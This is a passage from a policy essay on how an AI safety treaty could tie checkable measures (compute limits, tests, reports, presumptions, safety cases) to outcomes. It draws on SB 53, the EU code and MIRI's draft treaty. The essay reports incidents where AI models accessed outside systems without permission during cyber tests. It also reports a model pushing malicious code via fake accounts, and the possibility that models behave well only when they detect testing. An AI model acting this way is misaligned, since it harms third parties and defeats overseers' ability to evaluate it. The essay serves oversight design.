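A government that finds a pathogen-capable model and reports it accurately has complied with the testing clause, even if it lets the company keep the model. SB 53 has a similar gap. A developer must summarise what its assessment found and follow its own framework, but the law itself does not bar it from releasing a model that the assessment found dangerous. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

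The EU code goes further by requiring a signatory that judges a model's risk unacceptable to act, for example by holding back the release.

In one real case, Anthropic itself decided what would follow from its biological tests. In May 2025 the company said it could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction. Its own policy then called for stronger filters and tighter security, and it released the model with both. The testing clause would have required only the test and the report, not the filters or the added security.

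Public safety then depended on Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in these filters that it had not noticed earlier. It raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk, though still no higher than "low". An inspector who checked only that the biology tests had taken place would have missed the gap, because it was in the filters.

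A government may have stronger reasons than a company to keep a dangerous model. If a state laboratory trains a model that can design pathogens, the armed forces may see it as an asset, and reporting it to the other parties may serve as a threat. Drafters can write a consequence for dangerous results into the treaty, but somebody still has to decide when a result is bad enough to trigger it.

### Companies that write their own standards

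Under SB 53, the company writes its own framework and decides how demanding to make it. The state can punish the company for not following the framework, so a modest framework is as easy to comply with as a modest national plan.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that the company had not put them in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. The dispute was about what OpenAI's own framework meant, and could have been settled without finding out how dangerous the model was.

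Companies can also rewrite their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's main safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also objects to a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. Anthropic published this framework to comply with SB 53, so it is presumably the one that California would enforce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some force for a company acting alone, because it would lose ground to its rivals if it stopped, but it would have less force under a treaty that bound the rivals too.

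Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) revises the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds aren't necessarily weaker. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, had criticised Anthropic's previous report on this subject, saying the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

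Whoever sets a threshold usually also decides whether a model has crossed it, and outsiders may read the evidence differently. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under a law that enforces each company's own framework, whether any duty applies can depend on a judgment this uncertain.

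The EU code has a milder version of the problem. Signatories choose the level of risk they will accept, but they have to justify it to the AI Office, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

Regulators rely on companies partly because nobody else has a finished standard to offer. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July incident at OpenAI, makes this point about loss of control in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that companies' safety claims are far too general to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. She thinks it is premature to concentrate on auditing when the claims to audit barely exist.

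Under a treaty that required due diligence, a state could not defend itself simply by pointing to what its companies had promised, because courts judge diligence objectively. But a judge who wants to know what a reasonable developer does will look at the handful of leading developers. If they all skip a precaution, a state that lets its companies skip it too will be harder to fault.

### Measures that stop tracking the danger

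A required measure can stop addressing the danger even while everyone carries it out. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers often cannot write their purpose into a rule, so they use a term or a number that stands in for it. The rule is misspecified when the stand-in no longer serves the purpose. The word comes from AI research. OpenAI, for example, trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the program learned to drive in circles and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race.

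American export controls on supercomputers show the problem developing over time. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon became that fast, so the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, after several more increases, 85,000 million in 2000, more than four hundred times the original figure. By then engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines could no longer control access to that much computing power, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

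Treaties have the same weakness. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union soon developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, an object is not "in orbit" until it has gone round once, so the missile did not violate the treaty, even though it could approach the United States while avoiding its early warning radars. The two governments agreed to ban such missiles in a 1979 arms control treaty, but it never entered into force.

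#### Training compute as a stand-in

The thresholds in the EU and California use training compute as a stand-in for dangerous capability. The article gives a small example of how quickly this can go out of date. The cost of training a program to classify images in a standard collection with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware brings more developers above a fixed threshold, including many whose models are no longer remarkable, while better algorithms let dangerous models fall below it.

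Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. Suppose a treaty set a threshold of 10^25 operations and that trend continued. Three years later, a capability that took 10^25 operations at signing would take about 4 × 10^23, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and presented it as comparable to leading American models. Epoch AI estimated that its training took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can still place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk group if its capabilities warrant it, but a rule based only on compute would miss such a model.

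Replacing the compute threshold with a list of tests would not remove the problem, because tests also become outdated as models improve. The ai.rud.is post says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have become too easy for its models. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, and could not find one. METR judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on general trends and information from Anthropic. If a treaty required states to run those 38 tasks, every state could keep complying long after the scores had stopped distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones.

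The Institute for Law & AI's article recommends that lawmakers avoid proxies where they can, write the purpose into the rule, and review and update the rule often. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is more sceptical of the usual response of building a new test whenever an old one fails. It argues that regulators should design oversight that can detect when its own instruments are losing accuracy. For a treaty, this could mean asking an expert body each year whether a passing score still means what it did when the parties chose the test.

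### Failures during careful testing

In summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had acted against outside systems without permission. In two of these cases, people were doing the testing that a testing clause would require.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error by an outside test provider had left the models online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

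AISI reported its own incident on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. AISI says that no harm resulted.

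In both cases, skilled people were running demanding tests and had turned off the models' safeguards. Testing a model's full ability requires this, but it also removes a layer of protection while the model is working. A testing clause would lead more governments and companies to run such tests, some with less experience than AISI, so its drafters would also have to specify how testers must contain the model.

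#### Did anyone have to report the incidents?

Anthropic and AISI published accounts of their incidents, though California's SB 53 probably did not require a report. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of a model that leads to injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. On the public facts, the incidents seem to fall outside all of these. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, but it is unclear how this applies to a test that goes wrong before release.

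The January incident would have been reported late even under a clear reporting duty, because SB 53's fifteen-day deadline runs from discovery and Anthropic discovered the incident in August. A company that searches its records badly can discover incidents late and still meet such a deadline every time.

The reports did lead to changes. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic changed its security practices, and Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of part of this training on 18 August, according to Axios. OpenAI's July incident had involved unreleased models, so the duties to publish a report at release did not yet apply.

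Earlier reports of the models' faults had not prevented the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company says it had described both faults in previous system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. It then went on running models with these faults in an environment that failed to contain them.

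It is also hard to tell whether newer models have improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be more likely to notice that they are being tested, in which case the aggressive behaviour could return outside tests.

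#### METR's October review

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the claim was correct as of July. They credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

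The review was short and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but removed nothing.

Anthropic had done nearly everything that a duty to assess and report would require. It had analysed the risk at length, published the analysis, and shown a fuller version to an outside reviewer. It had also admitted lapses. The table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and another of training a model directly on misaligned behaviour. If METR is right, the outcome was still safe mostly because the models were not yet able to cause a catastrophe. More capable models would remove that protection, even if the company kept filing reports of the same quality.

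### What testing and reporting achieve

Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from tests, records and reports. Anthropic's own search missed a fourth incident, which it found while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Because it had kept its records, it could then scan about 481 million transcripts, and it found no other incident as serious.

Critics can also check a developer's reasoning for errors if it is published along with the conclusion. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low, and cited a survey of how people used its model. In its May review, METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence,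 including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with its comments.

Inspectors also gain skill and access by doing the work. In June METR tested Mythos 5 before its release through an API, which lets outside programs send tasks to a model. METR had a little extra information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that by October a METR team had begun to receive the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had earlier taken part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. A treaty would need people with this kind of experience, and few exist so far.

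Inspectors who are given access cannot always show the public what they found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. But readers had to trust METR's judgment on the central question, which a rival government would be much less willing to do.

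Cotra argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then learn enough about each other's safety methods to try them, and scientists with no stake in the industry could help set standards. The public could also judge whether an evaluator had done a good job or been too friendly to the company.

Testing has delayed releases as well. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, because it wanted to run more safety tests and could not recall the weights once they were public. Its staff trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking, and concluded that these stayed below the company's "high" risk level. OpenAI released the model in August. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among decisions that were costly to Anthropic and good for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were costly but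 thinks other considerations forced several of them.

The companies made these choices themselves and set the length of each delay. The record therefore shows that bad or uncertain results can slow a developer that is willing to slow down. It provides much less evidence about unwilling developers, which are the ones a treaty must address.

Governments can tighten a required measure once they see how companies respond to it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply. A year later the Commerce Department banned exports of the modified chips and waived the usual thirty-day wait, so the new rule took effect in less than a week. A single government can change its own regulations this way, but the parties to a treaty would normally have to agree to each change unless they had given some body the power to make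 it.

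## How can a treaty tie verifiable measures to an outcome?

The treaty MIRI drafted in 2025 includes a body with this kind of power. It also has several provisions that connect things inspectors can check, such as the size of a training run, to an outcome they can't, such as whether anyone is building a superintelligence. Drafters who want a much narrower rule than MIRI's halt, such as the pathogen rule, could borrow most of these provisions.

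MIRI published two versions of its draft treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other, which has a different governing body, is an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In both, the drafters call their text an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law.

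### Presuming the purpose of a training run

Article I bans an outcome by forbidding parties to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, or to seek to do so. MIRI defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could establish whether a program in a data centre meets that definition.

Article II deals with this problem through a presumption, a rule that treats one proven fact as proof of another. If a project exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation from its agency, the parties must assume that the project's aim is superintelligence. Suppose an inspector works out from chip counts and power records that a company has used 3 × 10^24 operations on one training run. The limit is 10^24, and the agency has no record of approving the run. Because of the presumption, she needs no further evidence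 to show that the run breaks both the limit and Article I, which covers attempts to develop superintelligence as well as success.

The run was a breach even without the presumption, which mainly affects what other states may do about the run. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against activities aimed at superintelligence, if there is credible evidence and the action is necessary and proportionate. Parties can sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. Without the presumption, the accused government could say that it had only broken a technical limit while training a large medical model. Neither version sets out a way for the government to disprove the presumption.

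Older arms control treaties have similar rules. Satellite images can show a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile carries. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count a missile as carrying several warheads if either side had tested that type with several. The missile then counted toward its owner's limit on multiple-warhead missiles even if it carried only one. SALT II never entered into force, but the START I treaty of 1991 also counted warheads by type of missile.

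### Where MIRI draws the line

| Training run | What a state owes |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | A report before the run starts; the agency can then monitor it and order a pause |
| Above 10^24 | A ban, unless the agency grants an exception |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | A ban, unless the agency grants an exception |

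Nobody may keep a group of more than sixteen H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips could carry out 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limiting capabilities would have been preferable. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late, whereas engineers can estimate a run's compute before it starts. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so any limit is a gamble. It chose a low one because the danger could be close. A run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars and is smaller than the one that produced the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

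One commenter on MIRI's post warned that officials may dismiss a ban at 10^24 operations as extreme, since the EU's threshold is ten times higher and California's a hundred times higher. Another thought it possible that superintelligence needs only 10^20 operations, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. The commenter argued that a limit that low would be impractical to enforce, so governments need a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing it. A presumption based on size would not help in that case, because it wouldn't apply to runs below the limit.

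MIRI's proposed treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise soon make its compute limit outdated. At the rate of progress given in *An International Agreement*, without these restrictions the agency would have to cut the limit after a little more than four years to 10^22 operations, which sixteen chips can perform in a week. The treaty would therefore ban work on more efficient training methods, and states would have to monitor researchers as well as data centres. Research is harder to check than compute. If someone secretly finds a better method, the limit will no longer reflect the danger, and inspectors may not know.

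### Who can move the line

Both versions set up an agency with a technical staff under a Director-General. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after thirty days unless a council of governments approves it.

The versions differ over that council. In *A Draft of a Treaty*, it has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can approve the change if they fail to reach consensus within 24 hours. In *An International Agreement*, the council starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. If the Director-General lowered the limit and China objected, the old limit would return within thirty days. Two rivals might accept mutual vetoes more readily than the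 risk of being outvoted, but either could block every permanent change.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best precedent for adjustable limits. A two-thirds vote of its parties can tighten the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the tighter cuts also bind the states that voted against them. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1998. By 1992 the parties had agreed to end production by 1996. But producers had substitutes by then, so agreeing was much easier for governments than lowering a limit on AI training would be.

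The EU's experience is less encouraging. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. By April 2026, experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, although the Commission can change it without the member states negotiating a new law.

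Technical progress leads MIRI to lower its limit, which represents a fixed level of danger, but it leads the French and German governments to ask for a higher EU threshold, which is supposed to identify the most advanced models. A treaty that lets an agency "update" a limit should therefore say what the limit represents. Otherwise parties could push it in opposite directions and each claim to be keeping it current.

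### A presumption that the accused can rebut

A developer can rebut the EU's presumption about models above 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows its model will pass the threshold, and it can submit evidence that the model is an exception for the Commission to judge. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission rejects the arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a long dispute does not postpone them.

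Winning such an argument may be difficult. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the criteria as qualitative and discretionary. The developer has to supply the evidence, and it can't win by showing that its safeguards have reduced the risk. The Commission also has wide discretion to decide which models count as the most advanced.

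A rebuttable presumption would suit the pathogen rule. The clause might read: "A large model that has not passed the agreed tests counts as a pathogen-capable model until it does." If the tests catch 70% of capable models, a government that submits a capable model has a 30% chance of a clean result, while one that refuses has none, so refusing does not help. A government with a harmless model can usually clear it by running the tests. The clause also covers states that are merely careless, which could leave every model untested under a bare ban without breaking any rule. It can only work for models that inspectors know about.

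A harmless project can suffer badly from a presumption that nobody can rebut. Let q be the share of dangerous projects among those that the presumption covers, L the cost of letting a dangerous one continue, and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Allowing every project costs qL per project on average, and stopping every project costs (1 − q)C. Stopping them is better if:

q > C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times C, the presumption is worth having when q, the share of projects that are dangerous, is more than one in a hundred. Much of the disagreement about MIRI's draft is about the size of these quantities. If a mistake means extinction, L is so large that almost any q justifies the presumption. People who consider extinction far-fetched will mostly notice the medical and scientific models that the presumption prevented.

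C also depends on the consequences of the presumption. A wrongly classified developer has to do extra paperwork and testing under the EU's rule, whereas under MIRI's a foreign government might bomb its data centre, which might lead to war between the two countries. MIRI's drafters accept that some large runs are harmless and let the agency make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. In *A Draft of a Treaty*, an exception needs two-thirds of the council, but one official can lower the limit for everyone for thirty days. This procedure favours caution, so a developer who needs an exception quickly may not get one.

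### When a test result triggers a duty

A treaty can also require a state to act if a test finds a given capability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, explained this idea when it was still at an early stage. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer waits until they are. Karnofsky helped develop the approach and is married to the president of Anthropic, which has adopted a version of it.

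His worked example is close to the pathogen rule. It considers someone with a college education, no special expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses a tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

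Conditional commitments are attractive partly because people who think dangerous models are imminent and people who think they are decades away can sign the same one. The second group expects it to require little beyond testing. Fisheries managers use a similar method. Under a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks, states should set reference points that trigger action they have already agreed on, so that they don't have to negotiate a smaller catch after a stock declines.

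A duty to stop after a positive test is a conditional obligation of result. An inspector can check it easily if "stop" means something physical, such as sealing all copies of the model and shutting down the chips that run it. A duty to add safeguards is harder to check because the inspector must judge whether they are good enough. Karnofsky suggests having a team of skilled attackers try to get past the safeguards, and approving the safeguards only if the team fails. Like a clean capability test, such a failure is weak evidence, since a better team might have succeeded.

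#### Choosing the trigger

Testers have to use harmless substitutes for making a weapon. The most realistic tests give novices similar laboratory tasks, but they are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were quizzes, which are far easier than building a weapon. A model that does badly on a quiz is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the duty begins when the tests suggest the capability is close.

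The buffer has to cover the progress developers could make between tests, as well as any ability the testers failed to bring out. The missed ability can be large. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, a bigger computing budget took the best models from 2-hour tasks to 14-hour ones, so a duty that began at 8 hours would have applied only with the bigger budget. The clause therefore has to fix the computing budget and the tools as well as the score.

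A trigger also makes testing less attractive. Under a plain duty to test and report, a government loses little by using the best test available, because a bad result has no legal consequence. Once a bad result means shutting down an expensive model, both the company and its government have reason to prefer a weak test. An outside tester would help, and so would combining the trigger with the presumption for untested models, so that a state can't avoid a bad result by skipping the test. Governments could still argue for easy tests while negotiating the treaty.

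#### What governments have adopted

Karnofsky expected companies to publish voluntary commitments for a year or two, followed by formal standards and outside audits, and perhaps regulation two or so years on. The laws arrived roughly on that schedule but in a weaker form, because companies still choose most of the tripwires under both the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53.

Karnofsky thought it was too early for laws to require particular commitments, but he wrote that regulators should eventually be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves. He suggested that companies could meanwhile include an escape clause that let them drop their commitments if a less careful rival was about to overtake them.

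No adopted international agreement requires a state to stop after a bad test result. MIRI's draft has a similar provision for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The agency can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" and maintain it until it judges the run safe to continue. This gives the agency far more discretion than a fixed score would. It can respond to a danger that nobody listed, but a government that loses an expensive model this way could argue that the agency made up the standard afterwards.

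### No development until someone shows it is safe

A treaty can go further and allow a project only if there is proof that it is safe. States did this for dumping waste at sea. A 1972 convention banned dumping the most dangerous materials and allowed much of the rest under permits. A 1996 protocol instead banned all dumping except for materials on a short list, which still need a permit. Under the protocol, a state must not dump a waste if it knows too little to assess its effects.

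MIRI's two versions differ on whether a training run can start if the agency doesn't act. In *A Draft of a Treaty*, a medium-sized run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond to the report within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. In *An International Agreement*, the run can't start until an American and a Chinese inspector at the site have both approved it in writing. An overworked agency therefore lets runs through under the first text and blocks them under the second.

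The agreement as a whole also reverses the burden of proof, since the halt lasts until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. MIRI's researchers suggest conditions for lifting it, including a research field with years of success in aligning AI, agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Nobody could meet these conditions for a single project, so even a careful company would have to wait. MIRI has not settled the details, and a council that had to agree unanimously might never lift the halt.

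#### Safety cases

When the burden of proof is on one developer, the developer usually has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and an operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case.

In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main arguments an AI developer could make for the safety of its model. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that the model can be trusted, or that other, credible AI systems judge it safe. Only the argument from inability would satisfy the pathogen ban, because a model with good filters still has the capability. The EU takes a similar view of developers who say that safeguards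 make their model an exception.

An argument from inability depends on tests that find nothing, so a reversed burden of proof can block harmless models if the tests miss some dangerous ones. In the earlier example, 200 of every 1,000 models have the capability, and the test catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Suppose the agency approves a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1%. A model that passes the test once still has about a 7% chance of being dangerous, so the agency would approve none of the 1,000 models, including the 800 harmless ones.

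Requiring a model to pass three tests that fail for different reasons would lower the chance that an approved model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and a harmless one with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The agency would then approve roughly 686 harmless models and 5 dangerous ones, so about 0.8% of approved models would be dangerous. It would still block 114 harmless models.

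This suggests that a reversed burden of proof is acceptable only where tests are good and independent, or where people could do without the technology. Where tests are poor, it amounts to a general ban, which MIRI's researchers want but the drafters of a pathogen rule probably don't.

### Duties to "ensure", with a rising standard

MIRI's Article V requires each party to "ensure" that every group of more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, is in a declared and monitored facility. Under the seabed chamber's reading of "ensure", a government that had searched diligently might have complied with the treaty even if a company hid forty chips in a warehouse. A stricter clause, under which undeclared chips put a state in breach whatever steps it took, would give the government a strong reason to search, but also a reason to keep quiet about what it found. Article IV already requires a party that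 discovers an oversized run to report and halt it, and the drafters could encourage self-reporting by treating states more leniently when they report their own violations.

A standard of effort can also become stricter on a schedule. The pathogen rule might require each party to use tests that detect a minimum share of a set of models known to have the capability, including some trained to hide it. The minimum might rise from 50% in the treaty's first year to 70% in the third and 95% in the fifth. Under the same assumptions as before, this increase would cut the chance that a cleared model has the capability from 12% to about 1%.

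Each state would owe a measure that others could check, and the measure would come closer to the outcome every few years. The scheme turns part of a vague duty of care into a number. Somebody would have to build the reference models and keep them secret, because a government that obtained them could tune its tests to find only those models. The parties would also have to decide what happens if researchers have no 95% test by year five. They would be tempted to postpone the deadline, but they could instead agree beforehand that models above a certain size must wait until such a test exists. That would automatically reverse the burden of proof, and governments might fund better tests to avoid it.

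### Who decides?

Each of these devices depends on someone judging whether a condition is met, and a rival will not accept the judgment of the state that benefits from it. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, a government that detects an unusual disease outbreak answers four questions about it, such as whether it could spread abroad, and must notify the World Health Organization if the answer to any two is yes. The government answers the questions itself, and it may fear that honest answers will lead to travel bans.

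In *A Draft of a Treaty*, a party with a concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the council can decide whether there was a violation, demand that the state give up chips, and call for sanctions. A majority of the council can also order a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site. MIRI modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which favours the accuser more because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under it.

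MIRI's *An International Agreement* requires the council to decide by consensus, so as long as the United States and China are its only members, it could presumably never rule against either of them. The paper relies instead on each government checking the other with its own inspectors and intelligence agencies. This is realistic about the two countries, but it leaves no neutral judge of whether a run was harmless.

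The problem is most serious for Protective Actions. A state that believes it has credible evidence can act first, and the council reviews the action afterwards. MIRI replies that governments would defend themselves with or without permission, and that a written rule at least adds conditions, such as trying sanctions first and publishing the reasons for an attack. That is a fair point about how governments are likely to behave, but the presumption makes an attack easier to justify legally, because the attacker needs evidence only of a large unauthorised run. A mistaken estimate of the chips in one building would then be enough to start a war that both sides could call lawful.

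### Four clauses and four cases

The table compares how four versions of the pathogen rule would work. In the first three cases the government has declared the model, and in the last it helps a company hide one. The model is harmless only where marked as such. The answers are inferences from the definitions and cases above, since no court has ruled on clauses like these.

| What happens | Bare ban on the capability | Duty to test and report | Due diligence duty | Duty to test, and to stop if the test is positive |
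| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent tests miss the capability | Breach. Nobody notices until a better test or a misuse reveals it | No breach | No breach if the state was otherwise careful | No breach |
| The state skips the tests and the model is harmless | No breach | Breach. Others notice the missing report | Probably a breach. Others notice only if they can see the state's records | Breach. Others notice the missing report |
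| Tests find the capability and the state keeps the model | Breach. Others may not notice, because the state need not report | No breach if the report is accurate. Others learn of the danger but have no complaint under this clause | Breach, unless strong safeguards count as enough. Others may not notice | Breach. Others notice if the model stays in use, but could miss a hidden copy |
| The government helps to train a capable model in secret | Breach. Others notice only if they find it, and must then prove what it can do | Breach. Others notice only if they find it, but finding it is enough | Breach. Others notice only if they find it, and must then show what the government knew | Breach. Others notice only if they find it, but finding it is enough |

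Adding the duty to stop changes only the third case. The accused state's own accurate report of a dangerous model becomes evidence of a breach instead of a complete defence.

A rebuttable presumption for untested models would make a difference in two more cases. A state that skipped the tests on a harmless model would be wrongly presumed to have a forbidden one, but it could correct this by running the tests. The presumption would not make secret models easier to find, but if one state found another's, it could treat the discovery as proof of the forbidden capability as well as of the missing test. The accused government would then have to produce the model to show that it lacked the capability.

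When competent tests miss the capability, the presumption doesn't help, because the model has passed. The state is in breach of the bare ban, but nobody knows it. Drafters can still prepare for the capability's later discovery. If the duty to stop depends only on the official tests, a government could keep using a model that had passed them even after an outside researcher had shown what it can do. A better clause would require the state to stop as soon as it receives credible evidence of the capability from any source, and to run the tests again. Stopping would not remove the copies that people had already made, so the clause works better the earlier it applies.
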